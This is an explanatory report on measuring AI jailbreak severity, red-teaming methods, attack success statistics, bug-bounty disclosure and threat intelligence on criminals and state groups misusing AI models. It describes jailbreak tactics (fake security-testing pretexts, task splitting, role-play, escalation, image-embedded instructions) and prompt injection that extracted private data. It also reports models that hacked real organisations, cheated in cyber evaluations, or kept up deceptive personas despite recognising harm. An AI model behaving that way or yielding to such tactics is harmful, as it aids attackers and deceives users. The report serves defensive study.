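
Neither jailbreak scale measures whether attackers are using a technique. Ease of discovery is the nearest substitute, but criminals may ignore a public technique and rely on a private one. Anthropic does consider active use when deciding how to respond. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

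The scales also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber compares a bypass of a customer service chatbot with the same bypass of a model that can change a company's live systems without supervision. Kumari reports that Microsoft likewise judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. Only the operator knows what its system can access, so the operator would have to adjust the developer's score. Resilient Cyber says most organisations never made the equivalent adjustment to CVSS scores.

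A jailbreak in which the user is the attacker may add little danger if he could get the same help elsewhere, so it makes sense to compare the bypass with what other tools offer. The same comparison would make no sense for a software flaw in a hospital's server, because the flaw endangers that hospital even if every other hospital has it too.

Measuring severity by capability gain also makes no sense for prompt injection. If a planted instruction gets a company's assistant to send out its customer records, the harm to the company is the same whether or not other companies' assistants would do likewise, because only that assistant has those records. For attacks that turn a system against its owner, CVSS, adjusted for what the system can reach, is a better starting point than capability gain.

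Resilient Cyber also warns that people may not trust a scale controlled by the companies whose models it rates. It favours building on AIVSS, a broader scoring system for weaknesses in AI that OWASP, a software security organisation, is developing. The article's author acknowledges that he is a founding member of AIVSS. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members too, so moving the scale to AIVSS would bring in more outsiders but would not remove the companies' influence.

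Independent assessment matters most for capability gain, because a score of zero on that factor overrides all the others. A public body such as CAISI or AISI could keep a private set of cyber tasks and regularly record which available models can do them, how reliably and with how many false alarms. When someone reported a new bypass, officials could compare it with those records within hours. In June, Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks reviewing the Amazon report while Fable 5 was unavailable.

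## Red teaming and what its results show

Developers can score a bypass only after somebody has found it. Red teams try to find bypasses before attackers do, and their results provide much of the evidence on how well safeguards work. But a result such as "2% of attacks succeeded" can mean very different things depending on who attacked, how often they tried and what counted as a success.

The term "red teaming" comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy and a blue team defends. Companies later applied it to their computer networks. Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams in 2018, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. It first looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older machine learning models. As chatbots spread, the team increasingly tested for harmful content too, and by October 2024 it had completed more than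 80 operations covering over 100 products.

### How red teaming differs from benchmarks and audits

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, which makes the models easy to compare. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the London organisation Tech against Terrorism gave 134 models 627 requests that a terrorist might need answered. Only two models provisionally passed. Of the others, 81 gave a complete answer and 51 gave useful advice. Using the same requests also lets testers change the user's stated purpose and keep everything else the same. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for those who said they were safety researchers.

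Red teamers can change their approach after each answer, as a real attacker would. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a benchmark measures only harms already defined, while a red team can discover new ones. For instance, when models became more persuasive, Microsoft's team began to investigate how a scammer could use them. Red teaming takes much more human effort than benchmarking, and its results are harder to compare because two teams rarely make the same attempts. A weakness that a red team discovers can become a question in the next benchmark.

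An auditor checks a developer's practices against a standard. She might ask whether the developer tested the version it released, whether the testers were independent and whether engineers fixed the problems the testers reported. She may never attack the model herself. If the standard requires a test but sets no pass mark, a developer with weak safeguards can pass the audit.

### One exercise from start to finish

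Suppose the library hires a red team to find out whether readers can get its assistant to reveal how novels end.

The library and the team first agree on the scope. They decide which version of the assistant to test, whether its classifier stays on, how long the test lasts and what is off limits, such as readers' borrowing records. They can also leave out attacks that have no chance of working. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, advise against testing a small model with an elaborate code it can't read.

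A test of hacking skills also needs a sealed-off environment, and some of the environments used in 2026 were faulty. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and OpenAI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had probably carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. In an AISI test, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026).

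The team then decides whom to imitate. A curious reader might have a free account, one evening and whatever tricks she can find online. A website that publishes spoilers might pay a specialist for a month's work. Government testers sometimes get more access than either would have. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI's access for its tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent included "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse. Testers can use these to study the filters separately from the refusals. This helps them find weaknesses faster, so the time they take is a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

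The testers begin by asking for endings directly, to check that the assistant normally refuses. They then try simple tricks, such as writing in another language or claiming to be the editor, and later combine them. Each time, they record the exact wording, the settings and the model version, because engineers can't easily repair a failure they can't reproduce. They also repeat each attempt, since the same prompt can produce different answers. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times.

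Someone then has to decide which answers count as successful attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI told their human graders to judge the substance of an answer and ignore its opening. By this standard, an attack on the library's assistant succeeds if the assistant apologises, says it can't discuss endings and then calls the gardener a thief, but fails if it cheerfully agrees to help and then describes the book's cover. Graders may also need to check how a model reached its result. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

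Once a red team has found a flaw, someone else usually fixes it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. Some fixes are quick. Burges Salmon reports that CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. Its demonstration combined conventional software flaws with prompt injection and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Weaknesses in a model's learned behaviour can take longer to fix. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found ways past them, including ciphers and universal jailbreaks. Anthropic responded by changing both individual filters and the design of the system.

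Finally, the team tests the repaired system by repeating the attacks that worked, trying variations on them and asking some ordinary questions. If the library has only blocked the word "gardener", the original attack will fail, but a reader can still learn that "the man with the roses" did it. Readers who want books about gardening will also get refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, an approach Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models. They add that attackers and defenders may achieve more by working together throughout, because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

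### What people and automated tools find

Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from their red teaming operations. The first is to consider what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses more danger when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with a short story.

Simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones. Researchers can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter a model's output, and use the results to build a string of characters that gets past its refusals. This usually requires full access to the model, which most companies don't give. Real attackers mostly write prompts by hand. When Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts images, it usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the instructions were written on an image.

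The team also recommends attacking the whole product and not just the model. In one operation, the testers found an attack that a test of the model alone would have missed. They used prompts in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions, then planted instructions that made the application write a program that ran those functions and extracted private user data.

Automated tools let a team try many more attacks. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT can rewrite a prompt in many ways, carry on a conversation with the target and score the answers. A team can also repeat an attack hundreds of times to measure how often it works, which is hard to do by hand.

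Red teaming still needs people to decide what to look for and to judge difficult answers. Microsoft found that a language model could reliably identify hate speech but was less dependable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, so the team brought in specialists. Testing in other languages also requires people who know the culture, because what counts as harmful varies. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, their refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though their safety training had been entirely in English. The library should therefore test its assistant in Portuguese before assuming it fails in that language.

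Some judgements depend on empathy, such as whether a chatbot's reply would comfort or harm a person in distress. Testers who make them may see a lot of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to let them step away from the work and to support their mental health.

In Timm and colleagues' results, one experienced red teamer found universal jailbreaks at a much higher rate than a random search that used the same list of techniques. Of the 500 combinations the red teamer chose, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 (1.8%) on Gemini.

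The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more efficiently. The expert's attacks did well where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and types of harm (1 would mean an identical order). But both were limited to techniques already on the list, so the experiment couldn't show whether a person would invent a new one. Automated tools can sometimes invent new techniques too. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

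### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that obtain the prohibited result. A low rate may still be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Gray Swan's results showed that real attackers may succeed less often than this formula predicts.

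The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks. If one useful answer was enough to fail Tech against Terrorism's test, a model with only a 0.5% chance of giving one to each of the 627 requests would have had about a 96% chance of failing. The fact that nearly every model failed is therefore weak evidence of how often each one gave dangerous help.

A single attack success rate can also hide how the successes are distributed. Suppose the library's red team tries each of 100 techniques on each of 20 novels, and 20 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 1%. If all 20 successes came from one technique, a reader who learns it can get the ending of every novel. If they came from 20 techniques that each worked on a different novel, she has to find the right technique for each book. The library can fix the first problem with one repair, but the second may need 20. This is why researchers count universal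 jailbreaks separately.

As with the browser tests of Opus 5, a run of failures only sets an upper limit on the true rate. After 1,000 failures in a row, that limit is the success rate p for which

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3%, because at any higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. This bound applies only to attacks that the testers draw from the same set in the same way, so a technique outside the set might still work every time.

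Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. Timm and colleagues used three automatic graders, which scored how fully an answer complied, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the system wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of successful attacks. At those error rates, if 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the graders would find about 76 of them and wrongly flag about 228 harmless ones, so three quarters of the reported successes would be false.

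A high threshold for "universal" largely removes the false positives but makes missed successes a bigger problem. In the final stage of FAR.AI's test, a technique had to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests, and the graders' false alarms would add fewer than two on average. But if the graders miss 23.6% of successes, a technique that works every time would score only about 76%, barely above the 75% threshold. In biology, where they missed about a third, it would typically score around 67% and fail. FAR.AI's counts are therefore probably too low, especially for biology. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may have missed some jailbreaks, but they don't think this affects the ranking of the models.

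### FAR.AI's test of four models

FAR.AI assembled 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, with a few of its own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play or a document with gaps to fill. Another 21 are additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

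The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half have an obviously harmful purpose, and the rest are technical requests designed to have so little legitimate use that assuming good intentions couldn't reasonably justify answering them. Experts agreed less about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where industrial and harmful uses overlap.

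Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each of its 1,500 combinations on eight requests per subject. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. The table shows how many were universal in at least one subject, and the average cost of finding one by random search.

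| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert's choices (500 tried) | Total | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost on Grok 4.5 fell to $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about fifteen minutes.

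The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. A beginner without the software might take much longer, while an expert who adapted his attacks to one model might need only a few tries.

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be sampling error, and it doesn't seem to come from the settings either. FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, but screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at only a medium level. It found no universal jailbreaks in their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and argue that other developers could use the same publicly described methods.

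A newer version of a model isn't necessarily safer. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in the other four subjects, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

All four models in the table now have successors: Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 and Grok 4.6. A company choosing a model today would need new results, but the table still shows that leading developers released products with very different levels of protection in the same summer.

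### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, apart from the scripted follow-ups. In a study published in May 2026, Conley and Chang tested what happens when an attacker can adapt. They sent 30,090 single prompts to 15 closed models and made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, using tactics such as personas, gradual escalation and rephrasing after a refusal. The table gives some of the success rates.

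| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as robust as Opus 4.5 on single prompts (the first column), but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only the single-prompt results would probably reject Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models in conversation. All three of Amazon's models did better in conversations than on single prompts. The requests in the two tests may also differ in content, so the number of turns might not explain the whole gap.

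The comparison between the two versions of Grok is cleaner, because Cisco ran the same tests on the same model and changed only one setting. Cisco's figures show that turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of attacks in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* correctly reported that reasoning made Grok less vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that it made Grok much more vulnerable. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose a lot of protection without realising it.

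Success rates varied far more between models than between tactics. Across all 15 models, gradual escalation succeeded 20.04% of the time and role-play 29.89%. For every tactic, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was about 80 to 90 percentage points. The tactic with the highest average success rate may therefore not be the most important one for a particular developer to defend against. Conley and Chang recommend publishing separate rates for each tactic.

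Some of the finer comparisons rest on very few attacks. The approximate margin of error for a success rate p measured over n attacks is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each model faced about 466 attacks in conversation, which gives GPT-5.4's rate a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. Its lead over GPT-5.2, whose rate was 23.50%, is too small to be meaningful. Cisco typically made only five attacks per model on each topic, so if three succeeded, the margin would be about 43 points. Conley and Chang warn against comparing models on individual topics.

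Cisco tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product would add, and it chose prompts that were likely to work. The rates therefore don't measure how likely an ordinary customer is to see something harmful. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that added guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Grok's developer have all released newer flagship models since the study.

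MLCommons compares a model's ordinary safety score with its score under attack and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. It tested 39 models, and none did as well under attack. The gap helps a developer see how much protection an attacker can remove, but it is a poor way to rank models. A model that behaves safely in 60% of ordinary tests and 55% of attacks has a gap of five points. One that scores 95% and 75% has a gap of 20 points but is safer in both.

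### How long AISI's experts need

AISI often reports how long its testers take to get past a model's safeguards. Its Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive model generations, according to Computer Weekly. Its testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their biological safeguards that year, and says the tests revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

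In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The team shared its findings with OpenAI so the company could work on a fix. The model was probably GPT-5.5, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak a few weeks later. The two results are compatible. AISI's testers could adapt their attacks, getting hacking tips is easier than getting answers to three quarters of all the requests in a subject, and OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime.

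Six hours is a long time for a casual user but very little for a criminal group. The figure also depends on the testers' skill and access. If AISI's team has become faster with practice, the rise from minutes to hours understates how much the safeguards have improved. Once someone publishes a technique, the next attacker may need only minutes to use it.

In its latest published safeguard test, from October 2026, AISI examined open-weight protein models, which anyone can download. The developers had removed hazardous material from the training data, and AISI found that this removed dangerous abilities without much damage to useful ones. But the protection might not last if someone trains the model further. A red team therefore has to test both how an open-weight model behaves at release and what an attacker could turn it into.

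### What a clean result does not prove

A single successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but red teaming can't rule out weaknesses, however many attacks fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that if a model has any chance of giving a particular answer, some long enough prompt will produce it. On that view, red teaming can only show how much effort and money an attack takes. The defender's aim is to raise that amount until an attack is no longer worthwhile.

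FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could still exist. An attacker needs only one, though they would probably have to try hundreds of combinations to find it.

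The test also left out what FAR.AI calls dynamic attacks, in which a program or person changes the prompt in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost more to run, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The omission is therefore serious for the two models that passed. AI Frontiers' report of a later universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol fits this concern.

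A red team can also find nothing because its attacks were poor. That is unlikely to explain FAR.AI's result, because the same attacks succeeded hundreds of times on the other two models. When a developer tests only its own product and finds nothing, outsiders have no such comparison and can't tell whether the safeguards are strong or the testers were weak. Running the same attacks on an older model with known weaknesses would help to show which.

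In November 2026 AISI published a case study on monitors for AI agents, which found that the way testers select attacks can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. The library would have this problem if it tested its assistant only with questions in code and then advertised it as spoiler-proof.

A test may also cover only part of the real risk. FAR.AI sent text to the models and read their replies, so it didn't test what an agent with tools would do. It also didn't test stolen accounts, or tasks that an attacker spreads over several conversations. A bank that uses one of these models to make payments would need to run its own tests on the finished system.

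A model that fails a red-teaming test isn't necessarily dangerous. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would give an attacker any uplift. The 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 show that its safeguards were easy to get past. Finding out how much a terrorist could have done with the answers would require specialists and a comparison with other sources.

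A clean red-teaming result is most informative when the developer publishes who the testers were, how many hours they worked, what access they had, which attacks they tried and which version they tested. A buyer can use a statement like "Ten experts failed to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours", but learns almost nothing from "Our model passed red teaming".

### How researchers report jailbreaks

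Many people who find jailbreaks work for neither the developer nor a government. In AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that these researchers often have no safe way to report what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so he has both experience of the subject and a professional interest in it.

In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes that paid researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's judgement of how serious the finding was. Google DeepMind, Meta and Grok's developer excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed Grok's developer in October 2025 about a universal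 jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims can be true of different jailbreaks. But even a weakness that takes a year to fix is worth knowing about, because the developer can watch for people exploiting it.

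Developers may have a less admirable reason to discourage reports. Legal scholars have warned that a company's record of known risks could help someone sue the company for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that this gives companies an incentive to leave reports unanswered, though they don't show that any company has done so for that reason.

The NDAs are the most disputed part of the existing programmes. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some secrecy makes sense, since a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer had blocked it. But Anthropic's agreement for weapons-related findings also bars researchers from disclosing jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A researcher whose technique works on several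 companies' models may not be free to warn the others.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for findings. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, the company should pay for cyber findings too, at least the serious ones.

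Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. The NDAs would also exempt reports to governments and other affected developers. Under their proposal, companies would publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale could supply some of those criteria. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum intends the scale as a standard across companies.

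In the longer term, they want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. Software security already has such an organisation in the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which since 1988 has accepted reports of flaws, arranged repairs among the companies concerned and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, although developers don't have to cooperate with it.

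The disclosure process used for software vulnerabilities needs some adjustment for jailbreaks, because there is often no clear date when a jailbreak is fixed. Retraining may cut its success rate from 80% to 3% without bringing it to zero. If researchers had to wait until the technique never worked, they might never publish. A fixed deadline of a few months is fairer, provided the published account leaves out the prompts. For the most dangerous biological and chemical findings, the prompts should probably stay secret permanently, while the public still learns which model failed, how badly, and how long the developer took to respond.

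## What threat intelligence has found attackers doing

Much of the evidence about real attackers comes from AI developers, because they can read conversations that nobody else sees. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually notices an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas a developer may find it while someone is still writing them. But the developer can no longer see the campaign once the posts leave its platform.

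### From a signal to a ban

Investigations can start with a classifier or a tip. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application, and investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. In two other cases, a research group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner reported a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a warning about fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

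Investigators look for links between accounts, such as shared internet addresses, payment details or working habits. In one case, they connected about 70 fake news websites to a single account because the sites shared a hosting setup and had published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. They traced the sites to an advertising agency in France.

Attribution, or working out who is behind an operation, often depends on what users reveal by accident. Members of three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with the model. Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its attributions. It gives most of the groups it describes a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group", which lets analysts track a group before they know who its members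 are.

The developer bans the accounts, shares identifying details with other companies and the authorities, and builds new detections based on the group's behaviour. The detections are needed because banned users come back, as the operator of the biology platform did within days. A ban also can't undo finished work. Banning a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service ended his development work, but the platform kept running on local computers with other models.

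### GTG-1002 and the pretext of security testing

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked like ordinary technical work.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available penetration-testing tools. The model ran the tools, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, and long stretches of the attack needed no human intervention.

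The pretext was plausible because an honest tester might use the same tools in the same order. The targets were more suspicious, since few testing firms would have permission to break into government systems in several countries at once. A developer that checked authorisation for each job would therefore have been more likely to catch the lie than one that judged the wording of each request.

### Four later operations

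By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated adopt this way of working. Free software helped them by providing much of the tooling they needed. The table describes four operations from Anthropic's report covering December 2025 to August 2026.

| Operation | Who was behind it | Targets | What AI added | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, apparently part of the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mainly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it | Chose targets and adjusted the automated workflows |
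| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Software suppliers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Finding exposed keys, exploring victims' systems and copying data | Set broad goals and demanded payment |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations, including companies and government agencies | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock | Developed tools, reviewed results and joined in break-ins |
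| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations | Scouting targets, reviewing code and building custom tools | Chose the cause and the targets |

GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and alter it until it went undetected. These products recognise known malware by its signature, so each new signature used to force attackers to rewrite their tools, which took time. Using agents this way weakened that defence, so defenders also need to watch for suspicious behaviour. For example, the group registered its own devices on victims' accounts, which rewriting the malware would not hide.

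In one intrusion, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. A company that reviews its security alerts each morning could easily be too late, so it needs automatic limits on bulk copying. It also can't rely on its systems being unusual and hard for outsiders to understand, because the attackers often didn't understand the systems themselves and left the details to the AI.

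GTG-10007 shows why technical skill has become a poor clue to who is behind an attack. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't claim all of them were real, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Investigators might once have taken such output as a sign of a well-staffed state agency.

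The hacktivist, GTG-50029, worked alone and broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, then built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement by name. The attacker also tampered with one victim's backups, so restoring them would have let the intrusion start again.

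Anthropic doesn't equate autonomy with harm. People directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic describes the uplift from AI in terms of speed, scale and depth, but these are informed judgements, because nobody can observe how the same group would have performed without AI.

Google's account from early in the year was more modest than Anthropic's. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described state-backed groups that used Gemini to research targets, write convincing fraudulent messages and fix code, but had not achieved breakthrough capabilities. The May edition (2026) reported a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google's analysts believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case they had identified. Google and Anthropic observe different users, so some of the difference between their accounts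 may reflect who uses which model.

### How attackers disguised their requests

The disguises Anthropic describes are mostly simpler than the ciphers researchers test. An Iranian group developing malware first made openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine in ten of them. The safeguards were less effective when the group broke its projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Weapons developers also split their work this way.

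Some users reworded their requests without changing their aim. The operator of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia asked for help with a document that Claude identified as political defamation. Claude refused, and the operator then negotiated more neutral wording and kept building towards the same capability. A safeguard that responded to words such as "defamation" would have missed the second version.

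Other attackers kept trying after a refusal. In an operation linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude refused to produce a report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In a related case, the model complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Investigators can therefore use a refusal as a warning about what the account does next.

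A China-based company ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the profiles on them as human, but used Claude to play over 4,700 of them in conversations with at least 25,000 users. The system prompt hid this purpose by looking like that of an ordinary role-play product, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few cases, including one in which a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing in small open models.

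One AI laboratory searched for bypasses much as a red team would. It wanted to extract Claude's reasoning to train its own model, a practice called distillation. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the laboratory could identify the techniques that worked and used them in a larger campaign, so the low success rate gave little protection.

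### What a false contest leaves in the traffic

Attackers who pose as security researchers can also leave traces outside the conversation. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026) describes attacks that the cloud security company Sysdig observed in June. One attacker targeted five applications within 18 hours, using publicly known flaws. Software that contacts a website normally sends a label identifying itself, such as a browser's name. This attacker's labels often mentioned a capture-the-flag contest or the catalogue number of the flaw. Similar labels appeared in passwords and in the names of keys that attackers created.

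Clark argues that a coding assistant might label such a tool as an attack because it tends to name things after prominent words in the request. A person writing the tool would gain nothing by doing this. If an attacker asks for code to test a flaw and claims it is for a contest, the assistant may put both details into the names, and the attacker then uses the code without checking them.

Defenders can flag any request whose label names a catalogued flaw, since legitimate software almost never labels requests this way. Sysdig now sends such requests to an analyst even if nothing else about them looks serious. The contest labels also caused some AI traffic-analysis tools to treat an attack as harmless. Clark therefore advises defenders to clean the label fields before a model reads them, and to tell the model that such labels are suspicious.

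Clark found the labels in traffic from ten internet addresses but never saw the attackers' prompts. Two attackers whom Sysdig tracks separately used identical labels. Clark thinks they probably gave similar prompts to an AI model independently, but a shared tool would explain the identical labels at least as well. It is also unclear whether the pretext was necessary, because there is no record of the same model refusing a request without it. These uncertainties hardly matter for detection, because the rule catches the label whatever produced it. Attackers can avoid the rule by deleting the label, so it will mainly catch careless attackers.

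The same pretext appears in prompts that developers have seen directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group quotes APT31, a China-based group, telling Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool. APT31 wanted help analysing weaknesses in specific American targets. Google says the activity triggered Gemini's safety responses, and the company disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

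### Stolen keys and resold access

An attacker whose account the developer has closed, or whose country it doesn't serve, can't regain access with a convincing story, but he can often buy it. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and abuse free-trial credits to resell access at a profit.

Many stolen keys come from customers who accidentally leave them in public code, websites or mobile apps. Anthropic explains that thieves can sell a key, use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, since the records point to the rightful owner. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations.

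Other attackers open accounts in bulk. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked group that tried to use a program to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. Another group used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling shares the cost and spreads an attack over many accounts, which makes the attack harder to monitor. Google suggests that developers look for the network traces of the pooling services.

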